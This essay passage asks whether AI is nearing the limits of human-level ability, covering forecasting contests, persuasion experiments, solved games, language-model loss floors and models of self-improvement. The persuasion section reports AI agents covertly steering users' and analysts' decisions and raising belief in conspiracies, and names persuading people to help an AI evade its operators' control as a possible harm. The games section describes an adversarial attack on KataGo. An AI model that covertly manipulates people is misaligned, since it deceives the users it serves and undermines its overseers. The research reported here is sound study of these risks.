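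Astral Codex Ten puts the Metaculus Pros about 0.13 Brier points ahead of someone who always says 50 per cent, which implies a score of roughly 0.12. In sports, prediction markets led the same baseline by only 0.04. The Pros have clearly found much more to predict in world events than markets have in sport, but their remaining error of 0.12 could be mostly irreducible or mostly avoidable.

Disagreement between forecasters can also reveal room for improvement. If two forecasters have equal Brier scores on the same questions and their forecasts differ by *d*, the average of their forecasts scores better by *d*²/4, so they cannot both be at the ceiling unless they agree. The spread of results in Metaculus's spring contest implies that on a typical question one team gave the actual outcome a probability about a fifth higher than the other, say 0.72 against 0.60. Averaging two equally good forecasts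 that far apart would improve the score by only about 0.004, although this method cannot detect mistakes that both teams share.

### What later scores could show

If AI is overtaking people, its lead over forecasters who work without AI should grow from round to round on shared questions. The gain should appear in resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. A gain in calibration alone would mean that AI avoids a human bias, an advantage Narayanan and Kapoor were unsure whether to count. If AI and people are both at the ceiling, more capable models and more research should stop improving the scores, and systems built in different ways should give the same probabilities. A growing AI lead would be more conclusive than a plateau, because AI systems could also level off for reasons other than a ceiling on forecasting.

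The latest Metaculus results look slightly more like levelling off. The bot team gained about 19 points in the roughly nine months between its spring 2025 and spring 2026 contests. At that pace, it would have been seven or eight points ahead by the summer, but it only drew level. The pace is uncertain, though, because the bots had not improved steadily over the first four seasons.

Telling the Future reports that top forecasters already use AI for research, so people and bots may be improving together. It also argues that AI systems are not close to their own ceiling, because some of their faults look easy to fix, such as failing to read web pages that people can read. AI systems now trade on prediction markets, some of them profitably. If they make market prices more accurate, an AI's lead over the market could shrink even as its forecasts get better.

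A new round of human forecasts will need many questions to measure the superforecasters' lead over the market precisely. With 57 settled market questions, the 95 per cent range for that lead runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Narrowing the range to 0.005 either side of the estimate would take about 650 questions.

### Mistakes that forecasters could have avoided

Barbara Mellers and her colleagues showed in 2015 that much of ordinary forecasters' error was avoidable. According to Hindustan Times, they found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days in advance as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days in advance. Anyone who had studied only the regular forecasters might have thought such accuracy impossible beyond 60 days. The finding does not show how far beyond 300 days a better forecaster could maintain that accuracy.

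Superforecasters have a harder time predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that in mid-2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In November, Claude and Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The forecast's Brier score was 0.90, worse than the 0.25 that a 50 per cent forecast would have scored.

One such miss proves little, because events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty. But Benjamin Todd found a wider pattern of underestimation when he scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the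 companies had reached 100 billion by July.

AI forecasters, like human ones, underestimated AI progress. The agreement between humans and AI therefore didn't show that they had reached the ceiling on forecasting accuracy. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past, may work badly for predicting AI progress. Forecasters who relied more on trends in computing power and model performance might have done better.

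Some evidence points the other way. AI's abilities tend to rise together, so the misses may amount to one large error instead of many separate ones. Forecasts for 2025 were mostly good, according to Epoch AI. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent, though forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. An older analysis from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that Metaculus users had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power. Superforecasters were also sometimes closer than AI experts. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat ForecastBench's human score by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, but AI had roughly matched that score five months after publication.

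### Long-range and conditional questions

The evidence for parity comes mostly from questions about the next few months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly. The next Metaculus Cup, which ends on 1 January 2027, again covers about four months. A contest announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* will admit AI systems and ask about events up to the end of 2027.

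Decisions often depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won the next election. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought it was still behind the best superforecasters. Cassi disagrees about its own system and already sells conditional forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, but its sales do not measure how accurate those forecasts are.

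The institute is now studying these questions in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see how often each outcome follows. They can then estimate the true probability *p* of an outcome, and therefore the irreducible error, *p*(1 − *p*), which no one can do for a real election.

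## Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction, made in April 2025, is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. AI systems have since beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers in text conversations. But those contests measured opinions and small donations, while the prediction is about choices that harm the person who makes them.

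### Why persuasion might have a low ceiling

Unlike a chess program forcing checkmate, a persuader needs the other person's cooperation. People can ignore an argument, ask a friend for advice or end the conversation. If someone has such good reasons to refuse that no argument would move them, even a perfect persuader would fail, and so would do no better than a human.

People also resist more when they know what a persuader wants. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot changed opinions on British policy less when it disclosed that it was trying to persuade. Settled views may be another obstacle. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that before the 2024 American election, chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, but moved opposition supporters in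 Canada and Poland by up to 10.

Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some behaviour unpredictable. If so, no observer could plan a long series of remarks certain to lead a particular person to a chosen act. But a political campaign only needs to persuade enough people overall, and chaos in individual brains doesn't prevent that.

### AI against champion debaters

The most thorough comparison of human and AI persuasion is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 295 people and several AI models tried to persuade 6,923 participants over 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers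 compared the change in ratings with that in a control group, which chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
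| AI | – | about 13 to 14 |

The human experts were experienced and had good reasons to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI, and the best could win £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

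For the second experiment, 43 debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement of 1.0 point could easily have been due to chance. The best debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, still well below the AI's.

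The AI moved opinions about 40 per cent further than coached champions did, so people were not at the limit in these conversations. This undermines the reasoning behind Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because they named persuasion as an area where human performance is near the limit.

But most of the effect was temporary. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The experiments also involved strangers who were paid to read each other's messages. Experienced negotiators might do better than debaters, and a friend or a doctor starts with trust that an anonymous partner lacks.

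### Speed and volume

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinions moved. Whether the claims were true mattered less, and participants largely could not tell. Personalisation also seems to matter little. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a large British study of 19 models in which presenting many facts worked well and tailoring arguments to each person's attitudes and background hardly helped. AI therefore gained its advantage without having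 to predict individuals, which makes chaos in the brain a weaker obstacle than it first appears.

Speed therefore mattered a lot in text persuasion, although in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss it for most tasks other than chess. They might answer that slow typing is a minor weakness, like the limited patience they were unsure how to count.

Simple tools might also remove it. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A team of debaters with a library of prepared paragraphs could send many more facts in the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows humans to work in teams and use simple tools, so the study did not test the strongest human baseline they had in mind.

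### Whether the advantage keeps growing

AI's lead over people is recent. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI and people were about equally persuasive on average. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. This variation suggests that at least some models haven't reached a ceiling.

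But adding more claims has diminishing returns. In the data from Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasion rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. If the pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims in total.

Seven messages of 294 words each come to about 2,000 words, which take eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At the same density of facts, 114 claims would take about 25 minutes to read, longer than the whole conversation. The reader's speed would soon become the limit, so a better AI would have to achieve more with each word.

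*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, found something similar. Telling the AI to be concise halved the length of its messages and cut the number of claims by about a third, without detectably reducing its persuasive effect. Telling it to argue without facts sharply weakened the effect. The experiment could have missed a loss of a few points, but it suggests that the first facts produce most of the persuasive effect.

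### Whether a donation counts

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. These revised figures make the AI slightly more than three times as effective, up from nearly three times in the paper's first version. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

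Donating is against a person's self-interest in a narrow financial sense, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often give to charity voluntarily, and someone who wants to help children gets something they value in return. A more useful criterion is whether a person would still make the choice if they knew all the relevant facts, including what the persuader wanted. Donors who knew those facts would usually still give to Save the Children, but they wouldn't give the same money to a fake charity.

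By that criterion, the experiment does not refute the prediction. It shows that AI is much better than these professionals at getting people to do something cheap that many already approve of. The effect did not last. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Experiments with real petitions support the same conclusion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) studied 14,779 British adults and found that a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The AI mostly got people to act on their own views, which is easier than getting them to act against their interests.

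The petition experiments also show that success at changing opinions is a poor guide to success at changing behaviour. The AI models and strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. The AI had only a small effect when supporting the cause took effort. Participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition, and those who had talked to the AI clicked only 2.3 more times on average.

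AI can also spread false beliefs that harm the people who hold them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. But raising belief had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, so here too a change in belief did not reliably change behaviour.

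### Covert argument and the problem of attention

All these participants had agreed to a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group's chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

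Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The larger shift shows that people's views on the policy could change substantially. No human persuaders took part, so the 21-point shift doesn't measure how much better AI is than people at persuasion.

The smaller figure is evidence that a lack of opportunity and attention can limit persuasion more than a lack of skill does. A more capable chatbot would gain little if the subject seldom came up. It could raise the subject itself, but users might then notice and resist. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

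Political campaigns face the same problem. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent over 3 million text messages and had over 35,000 conversations with voters, roughly one for every 86 messages. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful, but far smaller than the low cost of running a chatbot would suggest.

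Covert influence can be much stronger when people have asked for help with a decision. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts evaluated a farming programme with an AI agent that secretly favoured certain methods. When the agent favoured the opposite of an analyst's first choice, the analyst switched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent when the agent agreed with that choice. But both options were reasonable, so the analysts lost nothing by switching. They were also already working with the agent and giving it their full attention.

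### Costly choices that nobody has tested

None of these experiments shows whether AI can outperform trained people at getting someone to make a seriously harmful choice. Hackenburg and colleagues say their results may not hold for higher-stakes outcomes, such as candidate choice in real elections, large or recurring donations and compliance with public-health policy. Handing over savings, revealing a password or helping an AI system evade its operators' control would be even closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

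Researchers cannot ethically talk participants into ruining themselves, so a direct test may never happen. Families have blamed chatbots for some users' suicides, but we cannot tell from individual cases whether a human manipulator would have had the same effect. Fraudsters regularly persuade people to give away their savings, so resistance has limits, but nobody has measured how often a skilled fraudster succeeds under conditions in which an AI could also be tested, which leaves no human baseline for comparison.

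A safer experiment could give participants enough money to matter to them and reward the persuader for talking them into a clearly bad bet. Human teams would need prepared material and time to practise, and participants would need to be free to leave or seek advice. If AI still won by a wide margin, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. If both sides nearly always failed, that would be the first direct evidence of a low limit on this kind of persuasion.

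## Games and text prediction, where the best possible score can be known or estimated

Researchers have calculated the best possible score for some games, so they can measure how far the best human players are from perfect play. Nobody knows the best possible score for forecasting elections or persuading voters.

### Checkers and chess endings

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their computers had worked on the proof, with interruptions, since 1989. The team worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all, then searched forward from the start of the game until play reached those positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the forward search took only about 10¹⁴ steps. Proving that a player can avoid losing requires only one good reply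 to each of the opponent's moves, so the program could ignore the other replies.

Yampolskiy gives checkers as an example of a problem that leaves no room for improvement once solved. Even before checkers was solved, the best human player had hardly any room to improve. Marion Tinsley lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995, two of them to Schaeffer's program Chinook. A perfect opponent would probably have drawn almost every game against him. As in tic-tac-toe, there was little room for improvement because the best people made almost no mistakes, not because good play was out of reach.

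Chess is too large to solve in this way, but researchers have built tables that give the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. A program builds the tables by working backwards from every checkmate. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. When no more positions can be marked as won or lost, the rest are draws.

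Strong players were much further from perfection in some of these endings than Tinsley was at checkers. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with king and queen against king and rook when the defender's moves came from a table built by Ken Thompson. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, and the rules allowed Browne 50. He failed, then studied the ending and tried again, capturing the rook on the 50th move. Experts had believed since 1851 that a knight could hold out against two bishops from a particular defensive position, until Thompson's tables showed in 1983 that the bishops win.

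Both endings are rare, so masters had little practice at them. In 2016 Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan used tables for up to six pieces to check moves from a huge number of ordinary games, including some by grandmasters. The best predictor of an error was the share of available moves that were mistakes, ahead of the player's rating and the time left on the clock. Grandmasters also erred more often as that share rose.

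### How far engines are above the best players

Chess players have Elo ratings, which convert into expected results. A win scores 1 and a draw scores ½. If a player's rating is *D* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Two players with equal ratings can each expect 0.5 points per game, and a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent can expect about 0.91. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen first in December 2026, at 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against one another, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May. If the two rating scales matched, Carlsen would be 988 points behind Stockfish and could expect 0.0034 points per game, or about one draw and 147 losses in 148 games.

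Human and engine ratings are not quite comparable, because a rating compares a player only with others in the same pool, and people and engines hardly ever play each other on equal terms. On a separate CCRL list for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions, Stockfish 18 is rated 4103. Handicap games give a rougher but more direct comparison. In 2016 an engine called Komodo played four games against Nakamura and gave him a starting advantage in each, such as an extra pawn. Komodo won one game and drew the other three, and engines have become much stronger since then.

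The computer scientist Kenneth Regan estimated the rating of perfect play by comparing players' ratings with the average size of their mistakes, as measured by a chess engine, and extending the trend to zero mistakes. This gave figures of around 3500 on the human scale. The method extrapolates from fallible players to a level none of them reached, and the engine is imperfect too, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on an exact figure. Against a player rated 3500, Carlsen could expect to score about 0.02 points per game. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, a perfect player could expect at least 0.5 against the same opponent.

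Chess engines may be much closer to perfect play than people are. If an engine lost 4 per cent of its games against a perfect opponent and drew the rest, the opponent would score 0.52 per game, which corresponds to a lead of only 14 rating points. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and think for days, nearly every game between leading players now ends in a draw.

Stockfish (2026) nevertheless reported in September that version 19 was up to 44 points stronger than version 18, enough to score 56 per cent against it. The developers usually test new versions from lopsided openings, because two strong engines draw too often from the normal starting position. So engines can still improve in difficult positions, but this may hardly change their results in normal games.

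In Go, machines opened a similar gap in less than two years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one in March 2016. Around the following New Year, a stronger version won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games, beat that version 89 games to 11.

Nobody has solved Go on a full board, but handicaps give a rough measure of the gap between the best human players and perfect play. In a handicap game, the weaker player places extra stones before the game begins. Professionals used to guess that they would need three or four extra stones to compete evenly with a perfect player. In January 2018 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost to the Chinese program Fine Art with a two-stone handicap in his favor.

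Even these programs were far from perfect. In 2022 and 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a program much stronger than any professional. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, mainly by letting it surround a group of stones and then encircling the surrounding stones, a danger that KataGo failed to detect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. A program that beats every champion can therefore still make large mistakes, and a better one may be possible.

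### How long machines took to pass people

If difficulty rose sharply at the human level, machines should have slowed down or stopped as they approached the best human performers. AI Impacts, the group Heninger and Johnson wrote for, studied how long machines took to cross the range of human ability. In chess, machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to clearly better than the champion. In Go they took more than 30 years, and in the video game StarCraft they took about 21 years to reach a high professional level. In ImageNet, a photograph-recognition test, they took only about three years to go from untrained to trained human performance.

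None of these records shows a barrier at the top of the human range. Chess programs kept improving after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The highest human rating stayed close to Kasparov's at the time, about 2800, but ratings compare players only with their contemporaries, so people may still have improved.

How long machines took to cross the human range also shows how wide it is. A beginner rated about 1,000 is 1,800 points below Carlsen, so Stockfish's lead of nearly 1,000 points over Carlsen is more than half the distance from beginner to champion. Even a machine that improves steadily might need decades to cross such a range, and someone watching partway through could mistake slow progress for a plateau.

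The sample favours tasks that machines eventually mastered, because a task on which they had stalled just below the best people would have no completed crossing to measure. Developers may also have worked harder and bought larger computers as they came close to beating a champion, which could hide an increase in difficulty. The records therefore rule out a general barrier at the human level but not a barrier on particular tasks.

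### Whether games are a special case

Narayanan and Kapoor object that chess rewards speed, which few real tasks require. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they also contrast games with driving. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar cycle, since a better car can drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but developing them took more than two decades because each step had to be safe.

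The claim about speed can be tested because an engine can play while looking at very few future positions before each move. In 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, and the version of Stockfish it played examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost 6. It judged each position better, which more than made up for being a thousand times slower.

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network on ten million games with evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish. To choose a move, the network judged each legal move once, without working through the opponent's replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, where ratings run higher than official ones. That is grandmaster strength, so a machine can play chess as well as very strong people without examining millions of positions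 before each move. However, Stockfish used search to produce the evaluations, so the network's skill still depended partly on fast calculation done in advance.

Passing the best people by a wide margin is harder without search. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5185 with search and 3055 when its network chose moves alone. The network alone was close in strength to the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, but well below the one that beat Lee Sedol. By the Elo formula, it would win about five games in a million against the full program. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that much of the superhuman lead in games depends on calculation.

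It is much less clear whether few real tasks reward such calculation. Search works well in games because a program can compute exactly what each move does and try millions of moves without risk. Mathematics and much of programming share these conditions, since a computer can check a proof or run a test. Nobody has an accurate simulator for running a company or treating a patient, so the size of the lead in chess is poor evidence about those tasks.

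Hidden information does not necessarily remove the machine's advantage either. In January 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit poker over 120,000 hands. Its average win per hand was about 15 per cent of the larger forced bet, even though nobody could predict the cards. But it had prepared with an enormous amount of computation, and the rules of poker are as exact as those of chess.

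### The floor in text prediction

Text prediction is closer to ordinary life than a board game is. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Because a writer could often continue in several ways, some error is unavoidable, and even the best possible model would have a loss above 0.

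In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that their loss roughly followed the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *A* and *B* are constants, and the fitted powers α and β were 0.34 and 0.28. The terms with *N* and *D* shrink towards zero as the model and its data grow. *E* is the irreducible term, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated at 1.69.

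For their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion adjustable values and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Only about 0.25 of this loss was avoidable. Making both the model and the data ten times as large would halve the avoidable part, but would take about 100 times as much computation.

The estimate of *E* is uncertain because it comes from extending a curve far beyond the measurements. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed much of the data from a chart, refitted the formula and got 1.82. Their fit puts Chinchilla's avoidable loss at only about 0.16. *E* is also the limit for models of one design as they grow without end, and a better design might reach a lower loss.

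People predict text much less accurately than this floor allows. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked volunteers to guess the next token in passages from the web. The volunteers were right less than a third of the time, while the largest GPT-3 model was right about half the time. To estimate a human loss without asking people to write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, the researchers ran another experiment in which volunteers saw the real next token beside one suggested by a small model and judged how likely each was to be real. In both experiments people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3.

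The volunteers had little practice at the task, which nobody needs in daily life, and tokens often split words in odd places. But machines still outscored them easily, so people were well below the best possible score despite the large irreducible error. A lead on one task can mean little, though, since the GPT-3 models were far worse than people at most kinds of reasoning.

### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

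In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major mathematical results. The typical (geometric average) probability that the models assigned to the correct token therefore rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47 per cent. These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's, because code is more predictable than ordinary web text.

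In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. According to the formula, progress should slow near a floor.

Before the break, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Someone who saw only that period might have estimated the floor at about 0.9. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then benefited from the delayed research all at once. OpenAI also attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and less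 to automation.

Some of the curve's shape could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the figures are adjusted for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new system uses them, the loss per token can rise even when the model is better. That could hide progress around that change, but it would not explain the fall in 2026. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 model on the same code with the same tokens and got 0.819, so OpenAI is not the only company below 0.9.

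Ability can also rise while the loss stays level. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. According to his figures, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability. Even a model with the lowest possible loss could therefore become more capable.

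The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when the loss began to fall faster but such indices showed no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

OpenAI says it does not know the floor for its code. The floor must be above zero, because programmers choose names and comments that nobody could predict with certainty, and below the lowest loss any model has reached. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed about two-thirds of GPT-3.5's avoidable loss if the floor is 0.65, but only one-third if it is 0.3. Nobody has published a human score on this code, so the gap between human performance and the floor is also unknown.

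A small remaining gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss could still matter a great deal. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a program works, and a better model raises the probability of the right choice there from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. The average loss falls by only (ln 90)/1,000, or 0.0045. OpenAI therefore expects that, near the floor, smaller improvements in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence.

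It also predicts important new abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace METR measured, a model at 0.76 would reach the middle of that range in about five months. If the loss levelled off above that range, the earlier plateau between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would be a reason to look for problems in training before concluding that the models had reached the lowest possible loss.

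## Whether diminishing returns keep AI near the human level

Even if the limit on intelligence is far above the human level, AI could stay near that level for a long time if each improvement required much more resources than the last. A machine slightly more intelligent than people might also change little if small advantages in intelligence have only small effects. These two claims need separate evidence, because an improvement can require a lot of resources and still be worth far more than the resources used.

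### Naam's machine that builds a weaker machine

In two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross, around the start of 2014, Naam argued that the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises steeply with its intelligence. If the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence, he concluded, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

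To see where the figure comes from, suppose the team has an ability of 1 and does one unit of design work a year. An AI of ability 2 then does two units a year. If a machine of ability *A* takes *A*² units to design, in a year the AI can design a machine of ability √2, or 1.41, which is about 70 per cent of its own ability.

By the same rule, however, the team needed four years to build the AI, since 2² is 4. If the AI also gets four years, it does eight units of work and can build a machine of ability √8, or 2.83. If every successor gets four years too, the next machines reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series levels off at 4. Naam's second post describes this kind of levelling off. A reader tried various rules in a spreadsheet, and Naam reported that almost any rule that made difficulty grow faster than intelligence prevented a runaway.

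But a limit of four times the team's ability is far above the human level. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes this point about Naam's argument in general. Self-improvement does not have to continue forever to matter, because the AI will have passed the human level by the time it stops improving.

The series levels off only because every machine starts its design from scratch. If the AI can build on its own design, it has to do only the extra work, *A*² − 4 units. Its eight units of work then produce a machine at √12, or 3.46, and the next two machines reach 5.08 and 6.80. Each step still takes more work than the last, but the machines keep improving without limit.

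Naam's model also assumes fixed resources. Branwen objects that an AI could at least copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor at almost no cost, and that a capable agent can acquire more computers. In the example, a hundred copies that divided the work perfectly would do 800 units in four years, enough to reach an ability of 28 even from scratch. Real copies would interfere with one another, and someone would have to pay for the computers.

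William Hertling's *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), a reply to Naam, compares the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several poorly known factors. AI's growth depends on at least two such factors, and a standard model from economics shows how they combine.

### When doublings get faster and when they get slower

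In the model, *A* is the level of technology, here the ability of AI, and *L* is the amount of research effort. Progress follows

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*f* × *L*^*g*.

The power *f* describes how past progress affects further progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made. The power *g* describes how much progress extra effort adds, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.

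While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as budgets and the supply of scientists. If AI does the research, *L* may grow in proportion to *A*, because a more capable AI is a more productive researcher. The equation then becomes, in suitable units,

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(*f* + *g*).

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *A*^(*f* + *g* − 1). If *f* + *g* is more than 1, this rate rises as *A* rises, so growth accelerates. If the sum is 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If the sum is less than 1, the rate falls as *A* rises. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − *f* − *g*) times as long as the one before.

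Suppose *f* is 0.5 and *g* is 1, so the sum is 1.5. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about eight and a half months and the third six. Ten doublings, which multiply ability by 1,024, take about 3.3 years.

If *f* is −0.5 and *g* is still 1, the sum is 0.5. The second doubling then takes 1.4 years, the third two years, and ten doublings take about 75 years. Once the machines can build on earlier designs, Naam's rule corresponds to an *f* of −1, and ten doublings take 1,023 years.

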